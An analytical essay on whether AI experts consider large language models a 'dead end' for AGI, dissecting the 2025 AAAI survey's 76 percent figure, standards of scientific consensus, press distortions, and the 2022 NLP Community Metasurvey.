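# Do AI Experts Regard Large Language Models as a Dead End? The Survey Evidence and the Public Record

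## What the claim can mean, and what would count as expert consensus

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns from very large amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Since 2025, press reports and some well-known researchers have called LLMs a "dead end" on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. Some of the reports present this as the common view of experts, most plainly Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree*. It rests on a 2025 survey in which 76 percent of respondents thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI. "Dead end" can stand for several claims, and people who study scientific agreement use very different standards for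 consensus, so both terms need defining before checking whether experts hold this view.

### How LLMs work, and what developers have added since 2024

Nearly all LLMs use the transformer, a network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. Its central operation, attention, gives more weight to the parts of the input that matter most for the next step, such as the noun that a pronoun stands for. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers run billions or trillions of examples through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of its internal connections (the parameters, or weights) to reduce its errors. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, pretraining takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, people rate the model's answers, and developers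 use the ratings to reward the kinds of answers people prefer.

Scaling means improving a model by adding computing power, data and parameters while the method stays the same. It became a central strategy of the industry because the returns were predictable. A model's prediction error falls roughly as a power law, in proportion to C^(−b), where C is the computing power used in training and b is a small constant. Each doubling of C then multiplies the error by the same factor, 2^(−b). If b is 0.05, a doubling cuts the error by about 3.4 percent, whatever the model's size.

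Optimists and sceptics can both point to this curve. It has held over several orders of magnitude, but each further reduction in error by the same proportion takes twice the resources of the one before. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) also note in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, that nobody has established how prediction error relates to general intelligence.

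Since 2024 a growing share of progress has come from other sources. Developers now apply reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones, to problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming. The resulting "reasoning" models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, and they can solve harder problems when given more computing power at the time of use. Developers also surround the model with software that supplies memory, a web browser and other tools, making it an agent that can pursue a task over many steps with little supervision. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes the gains since January 2025 increasingly to post-training and to computing power at the time of use, and less to model size alone.

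Researchers often speak of the "current paradigm", which usually means pretraining a large transformer and then training it further with human feedback and reinforcement learning. Surveys seldom define its limits. An LLM that calls a calculator probably falls within it. It is unclear whether an LLM with a permanent memory and a separate planning module does, and two respondents with the same expectations may classify it differently.

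The word "scaling" has the same problem. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind paper, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that each year computing power per dollar grows about 1.5 times, investment in hardware grows about 2.5 times, and better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result to about a third. Multiplying these gains gives 11.25, which they round down to tenfold yearly growth in "effective compute". Only the first two factors are scaling in the strict sense. The third comes largely from many small changes of method. A researcher who expects another decade of such ordinary progress to produce AGI could therefore truthfully say that scaling alone will not produce it.

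The meaning of AGI also varies. Genewein and colleagues use it for a system that performs at the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. Sarma and colleagues require a system that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level across many domains. They contrast this with a stricter definition from expert surveys, under which machines must outperform humans at every task. Someone may well expect scaled-up LLMs to meet the first definition but never the last.

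### Four claims in one phrase

"Dead end" can express at least four claims:

1. The *stagnation claim*: LLMs will soon stop improving.
2. The *insufficiency claim*: scaling current methods will not by itself produce AGI.
3. The *replacement claim*: AGI needs a different kind of system, in which LLMs play little or no part.
4. The *architecture claim*: another network design will supersede the transformer.

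In ordinary English, a dead end is a road that drivers can leave only by turning back, so the term best fits the replacement claim. The insufficiency claim is closer to a road that stops short of the town because its last stretch has not been built.

Press reports tend to conflate the four. The Live Science article moves from new models that "appear to stagnate" to the survey result on scaling, then to "fundamental limitations in their architecture", and then to probabilistic programming as a possible route towards AGI. It also describes reasoning models, and their combination with other systems, as a promising way forward, which fits poorly with its headline. TechRadar's *AGI is a pipe dream until we solve one big problem* (2025) reported from NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, that scaling had hit its limit and that AGI would need a fundamental overhaul of how people build and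 train AI. A reader cannot tell from this whether the researchers expected LLMs to stop improving or to keep improving without ever reaching AGI.

Single statements by famous people raise the same difficulty. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Demis Hassabis and Yann LeCun had both said at Davos that LLMs are not a path to human-level intelligence. Hassabis heads Google DeepMind and leads the development of its Gemini models. LeCun wants to replace LLMs with a different design. Fortune quoted Hassabis as saying that current systems are "nowhere near" AGI, but that is a statement about how far away the goal is, and someone could make it while believing any of the four claims or none.

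The stagnation claim is the easiest of the four to test because it specifies a date. Events up to late 2026 have gone against it. Genewein and colleagues list recent AI achievements that include hundreds of mathematical manuscripts from a single batch, many of them written out in the proof-checking language Lean, and the discovery of nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system. They still leave open the possibility that the current paradigm could reach its natural limits by the end of the decade, so a version of the claim with a later date may still come true.

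None of that weakens the insufficiency claim. Sarma and colleagues separate the two by asking whether the current trajectory will continue and, separately, whether it leads to the right destination. Among those who doubt that it does, some expect that a few well-aimed innovations, such as a better way of joining neural networks to explicit logical rules, will bring AGI in the 2030s or 2040s. Others believe that deep learning, the general method of training many-layered neural networks, has basic limits, and they expect AGI in the 2050s or later. Even the optimistic camp in this scheme allows for incremental improvements to the architecture and for tools around the model, so the line between "scaling suffices" and "scaling plus something" depends a good deal on who draws it.

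Unlike the other claims, the architecture claim has little to do with AGI. Engineers could drop the transformer next year for a design that does the same work more efficiently, and the result would still be a language model trained on text. The architecture claim would then be true and the replacement claim unaffected. Conversely, a system that learned from video to predict physical events, and hardly used text, might run entirely on transformers. If AGI turned out to need such a system, the replacement claim would be true and the architecture claim unaffected.

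A hypothetical researcher trains language models at a university and expects next year's models to be clearly better at programming and mathematics than this year's. She also thinks that no amount of extra text or computing power will teach a model to keep learning from its own experience after training ends, as people do, and she regards that ability as part of AGI. She proposes adding a lasting memory and a world model to an LLM. A world model is a learned model that predicts how an environment changes, including in response to actions. She has no opinion on the transformer's future.

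Suppose a researcher who has built her research programme on LLMs answers "unlikely" when a survey asks whether scaling current methods will produce AGI. A journalist may then count her among the scientists who regard LLMs as a dead end. She accepts the insufficiency claim but rejects the stagnation and replacement claims, and these positions are consistent.

Others have published views close to hers. The position paper *Agentic AI System Is a Foreseeable Pathway to AGI* (2026) grants that scaling is effective but argues that its marginal returns are shrinking, and looks to agentic systems rather than one ever larger model to get past the bottleneck. The paper makes the insufficiency claim but not the replacement claim, since the agents in common use today have an LLM at their centre.

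### How much agreement makes a consensus

No set level of agreement defines scientific consensus, and The Journalist's Resource, a reference site for reporters, warns them against assuming there is one. Two bodies of research have still needed to use numbers, and their numbers are rather different.

The lower figure comes from Delphi studies, which are common in medicine. The organisers put the same questions to a panel of specialists in at least two rounds and show the panel its interim results between rounds. The aim is usually to agree on a guideline or a definition. Diamond, Grant and colleagues (2014) reviewed a random sample of 100 such studies, of which 98 set out to assess consensus but only 72 defined it. The most common definition, used in 25 studies, was agreement by a certain percentage of panellists, and the median threshold was 75 percent.

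A newer and larger review, *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus* (Schifano and Niederberger, 2025), covers 287 studies and finds the same median threshold, 75 percent. Thresholds ranged from 40 to 100 percent, and more studies chose 70 percent (87 studies) or 80 percent (67) than 75 percent (49). *Delphi Technique in Health Sciences*, an overview of earlier reviews, includes one in which thresholds started at 20 percent. So 75 percent is a fair description of common practice but would make a poor rule.

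It also comes from an unusual setting. Delphi panels are small, with a median of 31 people in the first round of the studies that Schifano and Niederberger examined. The organisers choose panellists for their knowledge and don't claim that they represent a whole profession. Panellists also see how the others voted, and in one experiment described in the review, participants were more likely to move towards the group once its agreement had passed 75 percent. Part of the agreement in a final Delphi round therefore reflects the procedure. Agreement of 75 percent is arguably more impressive in a single survey, where nobody sees anyone else's answer, but a Delphi panel needs only enough agreement to issue a recommendation, while a headline that "scientists agree" describes the state of a field.

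Climate science is the better-known benchmark for consensus across a field. *Consensus revisited* (Myers, Doran and colleagues, 2021) surveyed geoscientists at universities and research institutions and found that between 91 and 100 percent agreed that human activity is warming the planet, depending on how expertise was defined. Consensus can also be measured by counting papers. A Cornell University study of 88,125 climate-related papers put agreement above 99.9 percent, compared with 97 percent in a 2013 count, according to Hoptown Chronicle's *Meteorologists and economic geologists join other earth scientists*.

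A survey will not reach 100 percent agreement even where the facts are hardly in dispute. Vickers, Adamo and colleagues (2024), in *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion*, asked scientists at 30 institutions in 12 countries whether they agreed that science had put it "beyond reasonable doubt" that a virus causes COVID-19. They chose the statement partly to see what a consensus looks like under their method. Of the 6,807 respondents, 93.2 percent agreed.

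Based on these cases, it is reasonable to say that experts have a consensus when roughly nine in ten or more of those with relevant knowledge accept the same specific proposition. Three in four is a clear majority, but it counts as consensus only by the custom of Delphi panels. The comparison with LLMs is limited because the climate and COVID-19 statements concern things that have already happened and that scientists can measure, whereas all four claims about LLMs are at least partly forecasts. Agreement on a forecast shows a shared expectation, which is weaker evidence of truth than agreement on something already measured.

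The words "the same specific proposition" matter as much as the number. Anyone who accepts the replacement claim must also accept the insufficiency claim, because if AGI needs a different kind of system, scaling the present kind will not produce it. Anyone who thinks LLMs will stall before they reach AGI must accept it too. The reverse does not hold, as the imagined researcher shows. People with different views can therefore give the same answer to a question about insufficiency, and the share who accept that claim is only an upper limit on the share who accept replacement.

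Suppose that 80 of 100 researchers doubt that scaling alone will produce AGI. Perhaps 25 of them want to start again without LLMs and the other 55 expect to build on them. The survey would report the same 80 percent if the split were 5 and 75, or 80 and none. Similarly, climate scientists agree almost unanimously that people are warming the planet, but that agreement does not extend to any particular forecast of how warm it will get.

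### Whose agreement counts

In 2009, Peter Doran and Maggie Zimmerman published the first large survey of climate opinion among Earth scientists. Monash Lens' *The scientific consensus on climate change gets even stronger* recounts that 80 percent of the Earth scientists agreed that humans were causing global warming, compared with 97.4 percent of those actively publishing on climate. The same survey could therefore show either a comfortable majority or a consensus, depending on which scientists were counted. Ten years later, Myers and colleagues still found a difference, with 98.7 percent agreement among 153 confirmed climate experts and 100 percent among those who had published at least 20 papers on the subject in five years.

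For LLMs it is harder to say where the gradient would lead, because no single group has the most expertise. Authors at the major machine-learning conferences know the methods at first hand, but many work on narrow technical problems and have no special reason to think about AGI. The members of a learned society for AI cover more of the field and its history. Some have spent their careers on symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and logic. They may see weaknesses in LLMs that others miss, or may simply prefer their own approach.

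Staff at the leading companies have a real advantage because they see unreleased models and internal results, while outsiders know little about how developers build the most advanced systems. These employees also tend to have a stake in the outcome, often because they own shares. Sarma and colleagues point out a related circularity: the firms with the largest investments often make the boldest forecasts. Cognitive scientists study human intelligence, the measure for AGI, but few of them have trained a large model.

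Vickers and colleagues argue for surveying a broad range of scientists, because narrow panels are small and prone to become echo chambers, and because scientists have used the notion of the "true expert" to shut out important voices. From the 1930s to the 1950s, scientists in the United States, Britain and Australia tended to dismiss continental drift as hopeless, while those in South Africa were more open to it, so the verdict depended on the country surveyed. On COVID-19, field of expertise made little difference, and 93.5 percent of physicists agreed, almost exactly the overall rate. But that question concerned a simple and famous fact. Whether scaling leads to AGI is a question that draws on machine learning, psychology and the economics of computing, and there is no reason to expect field of expertise to matter as little there.

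Their own sample also shows how a practical decision can settle the matter before anyone votes. They left out scientists in industry, who are hard to identify and whose e-mail addresses are seldom public. This excludes some relevant experts from a survey about viruses, but in a survey about LLMs it would exclude most of the people who build the leading models. If a panel mixes groups of unequal size, the largest group pulls the total towards its own opinion, as Schifano and Niederberger note. A single percentage for "AI experts" may therefore depend on how many people from each group happened to be invited.

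Most experts invited to a survey do not answer it. The result has self-selection bias if those who choose to answer the survey, or one section of it, hold different views from those who don't. Myers and colleagues invited 10,929 geoscientists, and 2,780 replied, about a quarter. Vickers and colleagues had a response rate of 33.9 percent. Halfway through their survey, agreement was 95.2 percent of 4,505 votes. By the end it was 93.2 percent of 6,807, so only about 89 percent of the later respondents, who had needed more time or a reminder, agreed. Those who never replied may have been even less convinced, though nobody can check.

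The wording of the question can shift results further. According to Sarma and colleagues, changing the framing while keeping the same definition of advanced AI moves expert estimates of its arrival by ten to fifteen years. Respondents also interpret the same words differently. One participant in the COVID-19 survey objected that a virus triggers the disease but that lifestyle and other illnesses are also among its causes. "Scaling", "current approaches" and "AGI" are much more open to interpretation than "caused", so two researchers who choose the same answer may have different futures in mind.

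## The AAAI survey of 2025 and its 76 percent figure

The 76 percent figure comes from a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a learned society for AI researchers. In March 2025 AAAI (2025) published the results in *Future of AI Research*, a report by a panel of 24 researchers led by Francesca Rossi of IBM Research, the society's president at the time. Most of the report is essays by the panel, but each of its 17 chapters also has a short summary of the wider AAAI community's views on the topic. The 76 percent figure is one number from the summary in the chapter on AGI.

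### Who answered

Rossi chose the panel, which worked from summer 2024 to spring 2025 and met in person for a day in January. AAAI's description of the project, reproduced in Language Log's *"AI" == "vehicle"?*, gives the number of researchers as 25, apparently because it includes Rossi. It also mentions 15 outside contributors. Three of them worked on the AGI chapter: deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, Peter Norvig of Google and Besmira Nushi of Microsoft Research. Rossi announced the finished report at AAAI's 2025 conference, according to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025).

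To supplement the panel's own views, AAAI's staff sent a long questionnaire to the society's community, and 475 people responded. About 20 percent were students. Sixty-seven percent were mainly affiliated with academia, and 19 percent worked in corporate research. North America accounted for 53 percent of respondents, Asia for 20 percent and Europe for 19 percent. Nearly all listed AI as one of their main fields, and some also worked in neuroscience, medicine, philosophy or economics.

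The respondents have relevant knowledge, but they come from a particular part of the field. University researchers outnumber corporate ones by more than three to one, and "corporate research" includes many more companies than the few that train the largest models. A doctoral student's answer counts as much as that of someone with 30 years in the field. Rossi's introduction gives the number of respondents but not the number of people invited, so there is no response rate to compare with the quarter or third that the surveys of geoscientists and of opinion on COVID-19 achieved.

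### What the question covered

The panel wrote on page 66 that 76 percent of respondents considered "scaling up current AI approaches" "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. It took this as a sign of doubt about whether "current machine learning paradigms are sufficient", which is almost word for word the insufficiency claim. The result does not address whether LLMs will stop progressing or what kind of system should come next.

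"Current AI approaches" is also a wider category than LLMs. It covers image generators, game-playing programs and robots that learn by trial and error in simulation, and a strict reader could add the logic-based solvers engineers use to verify computer chips. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, complains about this sort of breadth in another chapter of the report, *AI Perception vs. Reality*. He borrows a comparison from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. If English had only the word "vehicle" for bicycles, container ships and rockets, almost any statement about vehicles would be true of only a small fraction of them. Respondents faced a similar difficulty when they rated the prospects of "current AI approaches".

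If scaling up all the current approaches is unlikely to produce AGI, then scaling up LLMs, which are one of those approaches, is unlikely to produce it either. A journalist who replaces "scaling current AI approaches" with "scaling LLMs" is therefore making a valid inference. But the change hides the fact that respondents did not single out LLMs, and readers of the "dead end" headlines would naturally suppose that they had.

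What counts as a "current" approach changes quickly. The panel worked when companies had just begun to release reasoning models. Christian Bessiere, Holger Hoos and Subbarao Kambhampati, who chaired the chapter on reasoning, mention "large reasoning models" and neuro-symbolic systems, which join neural networks to explicit rules, as research into the weaknesses of pretrained models. In early 2025, respondents may have differed on whether reasoning models were a current approach or the kind of new idea that would need to be added to scaling. By late 2026 these models are standard products, and the same question would refer to a different set of methods.

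"Unlikely" is also vague, and might mean a 5 percent chance to one respondent and a 35 percent chance to another. The headline figure combines "unlikely" with "very unlikely", so it doesn't distinguish researchers who thought scaling had a small chance worth some funding from those who thought it had none. The other 24 percent didn't necessarily expect scaling to succeed, since some may have been undecided.

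### How many people the 76 percent represents

Respondents answered questions only on the themes that interested them, and the percentages in each chapter refer only to the people who chose that theme. Slightly over 55 percent of the 475 respondents chose reasoning. Brooks's theme, the gap between the perception of AI and its reality, drew 36 percent, and embodied AI, the study of agents that have a body and act in the physical world, drew 31 percent.

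The survey summaries in the chapters on AI agents and on ethics and safety give no such figure, but it can be estimated from the percentages they report. The summary on agents gives results to two decimal places, including 68.86, 54.49 and 59.88 percent. These correspond to 115, 91 and 100 people out of 167, and the other figures for the theme mostly fit the same total, which puts the share at about 35 percent. The results on ethics and safety fit a total of 160 people, or 34 percent. Of these five themes, then, only reasoning attracted more than half of the respondents.

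It is unclear how many respondents chose the AGI theme. Three widely read accounts of the survey, in Live Science, Futurism and Gizmodo, do not report the number. AGI may have drawn more people than robotics because it is a famous and contentious subject, but that is a guess. Without the number, the claim that 76 percent of 475 researchers doubted scaling is unsupported.

Let *r* be the share of the 475 respondents who answered the AGI question. Those who expressed doubt then make up 0.76*r* of the whole sample. The true share of doubters among all 475 must lie between 0.76*r*, if none of those who did not answer had doubts, and 0.76*r* + (1 − *r*), if all of them did.

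If *r* were 0.36, the share for Brooks's theme, used here for illustration, about 171 people would have answered and about 130 of them would have expressed doubt. The lower bound would be 0.76 × 0.36, or 27 percent. Adding the 64 percent who skipped the theme gives an upper bound of 91 percent. The table repeats the calculation for the three shares that the panel published. Its last column shows the level of agreement among people who skipped the theme that would bring agreement in the whole sample down to one half.

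| Share answering | Theme that had this share | Lowest possible agreement | Highest possible agreement | Agreement among the rest that gives 50% overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31% | Embodied AI | 24% | 93% | 38% |
| 36% | Perception and reality | 27% | 91% | 35% |
| 55% | Reasoning | 42% | 87% | 18% |

The lower bound reaches 50 percent only when *r* is about 66 percent, a larger share than any in the table. The published numbers therefore do not prove that at least half of the survey's respondents doubted scaling.

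The bounds describe extreme cases, however, and the last column is a better guide to what is plausible. With *r* at 36 percent, the sceptics would lose their majority only if fewer than 35 percent of the people who skipped the theme doubted scaling, compared with 76 percent of those who answered it. A gap that wide would require very strong self-selection, so it is reasonable to think that most of the 475 had doubts about scaling, though the size of the majority is unknown. By the same method, an overall figure of 90 percent, roughly the level that would count as a consensus, would require 98 percent of those who skipped the theme to share those doubts, which is hard to believe.

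Two of the chapters include explicit warnings about self-selection. Alan Mackworth of the University of British Columbia, who chaired the chapter on embodied AI, asked readers to keep the bias in mind because only about a third of respondents had chosen the theme. Brooks added the same caution to his own results. Of those who chose Mackworth's theme, 74 percent called it at least somewhat relevant to their own research, and 75 percent agreed that embodiment was important for the future of AI research. The theme could have attracted people who work on robots, who tend to think that robots matter, and this would raise the level of support the chapter reports.

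The direction of the bias is harder to guess for AGI. The theme may have attracted researchers who take AGI seriously and hope to build it, in which case the full sample was probably more sceptical than the 76 percent figure suggests. It may equally have attracted people who were tired of hearing about AGI and wanted to put their objections on record, in which case the full sample was less sceptical. The technology site TechSpot reports that only 23 percent gave priority to pursuing AGI directly, while 77 percent preferred to design systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit. If the same people answered both questions, enthusiasts for AGI did not dominate the group, but this doesn't show how many determined critics it included.

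Chance is a smaller source of error. If the 171 respondents had been a random sample, the usual margin of error on 76 percent would be about 6 percentage points in either direction. But they were volunteers from a group of volunteers, so the real uncertainty is larger, and no formula can correct for the unknown opinions of people who didn't answer.

### Other answers in the same survey

Several other results are consistent with the 76 percent figure and show more clearly what the respondents wanted instead of pure scaling.

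The most specific result comes from the reasoning theme, which about 260 people answered. Respondents chose the minimum percentage of symbolic AI techniques a system would need to reason at a human level. Half or more was the choice of 61.8 percent, including 24.8 percent who chose three-quarters or more. The other 38.2 percent chose a quarter or less. Since these two groups include everyone, the available answers seem to have come in steps of 25, so a respondent who thought 40 percent was about right had to round up or down.

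It is also unclear what such a percentage would measure. In an interview with IBM's magazine (Brodsky, *Beyond big models*), Rossi gave the example of a mixed system in which a language model produces an answer and a symbolic component checks whether it makes logical sense. That system is nearly all neural if measured by computing power, but half symbolic if measured by number of components. Two researchers who favoured the same design could therefore have given opposite answers to the question.

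The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* described the result as "a strong consensus" about the role of symbolic AI. But 61.8 percent falls short of even the looser standard of the Delphi panels, and because only 55 percent of respondents answered the questions on this theme, it represents about 160 people, or 34 percent of the 475. The result still shows that a substantial group of AI researchers expects human-level reasoning to need a large contribution from methods older than LLMs. That group may not represent the field well, because a chapter on reasoning will have attracted many people who work on logic.

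Even so, only 37.4 percent of the people who took this theme thought that a process must guarantee correct results to count as reasoning, and only 23.7 percent thought that it must use a formal system and a solver. Bessiere, Hoos and Kambhampati attributed these low figures to the recent focus on generative AI and suggested that their field should do more to publicise the successes of formal reasoning. By contrast, 76.9 percent rated the integration of learning and reasoning as very important, with a score of 6 or 7 out of 7.

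The survey comes closest to the architecture claim in its chapter on factuality. Henry Kautz of the University of Virginia, who chaired that chapter, reports that 73 percent of respondents considered research on new neural network architectures important or very important for making AI systems factual, and 77 percent said the same about making them trustworthy. Both figures were the highest on their lists. But wanting more research is a weaker claim than predicting that the transformer will fall out of use. In the same group, 70 percent also wanted external tools for checking facts, which developers can add to existing models. About 60 percent doubted that either factuality or trustworthiness would be solved soon.

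The replacement claim has the least support in the chapter on AI agents, chaired by Virginia Dignum of Umeå University and Michael Wooldridge of Oxford. LLMs were the most common technique among respondents who already used agents, at 29 percent. When asked about systems in which several LLM-based agents work together, 69 percent saw potential for collaborative problem-solving and 54 percent for distributed decision-making, and 51.5 percent considered such systems essential for sustainable AI. The same respondents also reported problems. About 60 percent pointed to a mismatch between the general knowledge of LLMs and the needs of specific systems, almost as many to the difficulty of interpreting them, and 51 percent to security risks.

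Some respondents' written comments criticised the field's heavy emphasis on LLMs, and a few asked whether the models were essential or merely a fashion. But Dignum and Wooldridge summarise the mood as "critical but open", with many respondents in favour of modular systems in which LLMs have a role but don't dominate. Researchers who considered LLMs a dead end would be unlikely to include them in the next generation of systems. Interest in agents in early 2025 also mostly meant interest in agents built on LLMs. As with the other themes, these responses represent only the people who chose to answer, about 167 in all.

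Rossi's own view matches this pattern. In the IBM interview, Rossi argued that today's models fail at simple arithmetic while solving difficult mathematics Olympiad problems, and that a better approach would combine pattern recognition with explicit reasoning. Rossi therefore considers neural networks insufficient but would keep them as part of the system. Rossi led the survey panel, but this is not a neutral reading of the results, because Rossi's employer researches such combinations in a project inspired by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast and slow thinking.

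The answers on policy help little in judging what respondents thought of LLMs. TechSpot reports that 70 percent opposed a halt to AGI research until full safety mechanisms are in place, and that 82 percent wanted AGI to be publicly owned if private companies develop it. A researcher could oppose a halt because AGI seems too remote to need one, and could support public ownership without thinking AGI feasible, because the question asked only what should happen if it were developed.

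### From the report to the "dead end" headlines

The figure circulated widely within weeks of publication. Some writers stayed close to the original. In a short post on the forum LessWrong, van der Weij kept the words "scaling current approaches" and added that respondents were mostly academics. Others changed what the 76 percent had doubted, who they were, or how strongly they had doubted it.

The first change was to the subject of the question. The Decoder put language models in its headline, although the article refers to scaling existing AI systems. Live Science went further and reported that 76 percent of respondents had judged "the scaling up of large language models". The survey's wording permits that inference, but Live Science presented it as the question the researchers had answered.

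A more serious change was the omission of the word "scaling". The New York Times wrote that more than three-quarters of respondents thought the methods behind today's technology were unlikely to lead to AGI. According to the excerpt in Slashdot's *Why We're Unlikely to Get Artificial General Intelligence Any Time Soon*, the newspaper also wrote that many scientists believe nobody will reach AGI without a new idea, something beyond neural networks that find patterns in data. A method can lead to AGI without being sufficient for it, as the propeller aircraft led to the jet. Respondents had answered a question about scaling up the methods, but the newspaper's version suggests that they had judged the methods themselves to be of little use for reaching AGI.

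News coverage also misdescribed the respondents. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* attributed the answer to "76% of 475 respondents", and Live Science also applied it to all 475. The mistake is understandable, because the sentence on page 66 refers simply to a majority of respondents. Live Science also called them "industry experts", although about two-thirds were in academia. Fortune (2025), carrying a story by the news agency AFP, made the opposite simplification and wrote that a majority of academics in the field appeared to back Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. LeCun had told the agency that "just scaling up LLMs" would not produce human-level AI. The survey supports that statement but not LeCun's preferred alternative to LLMs, though a reader of the article might easily think it supports both.

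AAAI surveyed its whole community, a fifth of the respondents were students, and the panel describes no second round. Posts on the internet have since wrongly described the survey as a Delphi study of leading AGI researchers. Delphi studies often set the threshold for consensus at 75 percent, so this description makes the 76 percent figure look like a formal finding of agreement that just passes.

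*Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions Into a Dead End*, Landymore's article for the technology site Futurism, keeps the phrase "scaling up" and concludes that scaling is widely seen as a dead end. "Dead end" is harsher than the survey's "unlikely", but the article correctly applies it to scaling and describes other ways of improving the models, such as giving them more time to work on an answer. The headline doesn't mention scaling. Live Science applied "dead end" to "current AI models" and added that "scientists agree".

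By then, press coverage was mixing the survey's findings with comments from interviews. Landymore quoted what Stuart Russell, a panel member and computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, had told New Scientist. Russell thought that investment on such a scale had always been misplaced and that the benefits of conventional scaling had levelled off about a year earlier. Live Science also interviewed Russell, and its passage on "fundamental limitations in their architecture" draws on that interview.

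Russell argues that current systems are large feedforward circuits, networks through which information passes in one direction from input to output. In his account, such a circuit has no compact way to express a general concept. It has to approximate the concept with a very large number of separate pieces, like a table that lists answers case by case, so it needs vast amounts of data and still has gaps between the pieces. As evidence, Russell pointed out that ordinary players can beat supposedly superhuman Go programs. One possible reply is that an LLM feeds each token it writes back into the network, so a reasoning model that works through many steps is more than a single pass through a circuit. The survey had no question on whether this removes the limitation or only makes it less visible.

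Other panel members gave different views in the same articles. Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University told Live Science that large technological advances had often taken 10 to 20 years to pay off, and that he expected many generative AI start-ups to fail and some to be "wildly successful". Kautz told Gizmodo that most people, including AI researchers, underestimate the best AI systems because their perceptions are a year or two out of date. If Kautz was right, some respondents in early 2025 were judging the models of 2023, which makes the survey's results harder to interpret.

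It also affects a second number reported with the first. Live Science reported that 79 percent of respondents thought perceptions of AI's capabilities did not match reality, and gave as reasons the levelling-off of test scores, the absence of GPT-5 (which OpenAI released later that year) and the Chinese company DeepSeek's success with cheaper models. Respondents had rated the statement that the current perception of AI matches the reality, which mentions none of these reasons, and 79 percent of the 36 percent who took the theme disagreed. Someone who shares Kautz's opinion that people underrate AI would also have disagreed. Brooks interpreted the answers as a complaint about hype, which is probably correct for most of the group, since 74 percent said in another answer that hype was driving the direction of AI research. Gizmodo reported this last figure as 74 percent of the 90 percent who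 saw some harm to research, but in Brooks's summary it is 74 of those 90 percentage points.

The headlines were partly right. About three in four of the AI researchers who answered the AGI question doubted that scaling up current methods would produce AGI, and a headline saying so would have stayed within the evidence. The results on symbolic methods are consistent with that doubt. The survey was good evidence against the idea, common among investors at the time, that the field as a whole expected bigger models to be enough. Landymore was right to call it a rebuff to the scaling strategy, and Live Science was right that at least one prominent member of the panel thought the trouble lay deep in the models' design.

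## Two surveys of language researchers, 2022 and 2025

Almost three years before AAAI published its report, researchers in natural language processing (NLP), which develops software for handling human language, answered a similar question about scaling. LLMs grew partly out of their work and then upended much of it. Two surveys recorded their opinions, the first shortly before ChatGPT appeared and the second two years afterwards. The first survey also measured how well the researchers knew each other's views.

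### The 2022 survey and its sample

By 2022, NLP researchers were openly arguing about scale. In an oral history by Quanta Magazine (2025), based on interviews with 19 current and former NLP researchers, Kalika Bali of Microsoft Research India recalls colleagues taking sides for or against a paper on the dangers of ever larger language models. Samuel Bowman, then at New York University and now at Anthropic, says the people in industry who did the early work on scaling had never been close to academic NLP, so each side poorly understood what the other believed.

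In May and June 2022, Bowman and ten colleagues ran the NLP Community Metasurvey to measure opinion directly, and they reported the results in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman et al., 2022). They aimed it at active researchers, defined as people with at least two papers in the previous three years at venues of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main learned society. By their count, 6,323 people qualified. The survey drew 480 complete responses, 327 from people who met the definition, and the published results cover only those 327.

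That is about 5 percent of the target group. The team had modelled its survey on Bourget and Chalmers's survey of professional philosophers. *On the Results of the PhilPapers Surveys* reports answers from 931 of the 1,974 philosophers targeted, or 47 percent.

The NLP team had a defined target group, so it could check its sample for bias, which is hard to do with AAAI's 475 volunteers. Fifty-eight percent of respondents lived in the United States, compared with 35 percent of ACL members, and only 8 percent lived in Asia and the Pacific, compared with 26 percent of members. Seventy-three percent were academics and 22 percent worked in industry. More than three-quarters followed NLP on Twitter, and 37 percent had heard of the survey there. While the survey was still open, the team noticed that few responses were coming from China and advertised on WeChat, with little success.

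Michael and colleagues did not reweight the answers to correct for these imbalances. In the version published at ACL's 2023 conference, they explain that they knew the make-up of ACL's membership but not that of its active authors. They also had so few respondents from Asia that giving each one more weight would mostly have amplified noise, and those few were probably unusual. The results are best read as the opinions of a fairly senior, largely American and academic part of the field.

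### What they thought about scaling, and what they thought others thought

The survey consisted mainly of statements that respondents could agree, weakly agree, weakly disagree or disagree with. They were instructed to pick a side even if they had only a slight preference. They could also call a statement ill-posed or decline to judge it, and the published percentages exclude those answers.

The statement on scaling was deliberately strong. Respondents had to assume "resources (i.e., compute and data) that could come to exist this century" and judge whether "scaled-up implementations of established existing techniques" would "be sufficient to practically solve any important real-world problem or application in NLP". Only 17 percent, or at most about 56 people, agreed or weakly agreed.

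At the end of each section, respondents also guessed what share of the target group would agree with each statement. They chose one of five ranges, from 0–20 percent to 80–100 percent, and the team averaged the midpoints. The average guess for the scaling statement was 47 percent, which was 30 points too high and the largest error in the survey. The table compares answers and guesses for the statements closest to the dispute over LLMs.

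| Statement, in brief | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques can solve any important NLP problem | 17% | 47% |
| The field focuses too much on scale | 72% | 58% |
| Some important problems will need explicit linguistic structure | 50% | 38% |
| Some important problems will need strong built-in assumptions designed by experts | 51% | 37% |
| A model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense | 51% | 49% |
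| Recent large-scale modelling is a significant step towards AGI | 57% | 57% |

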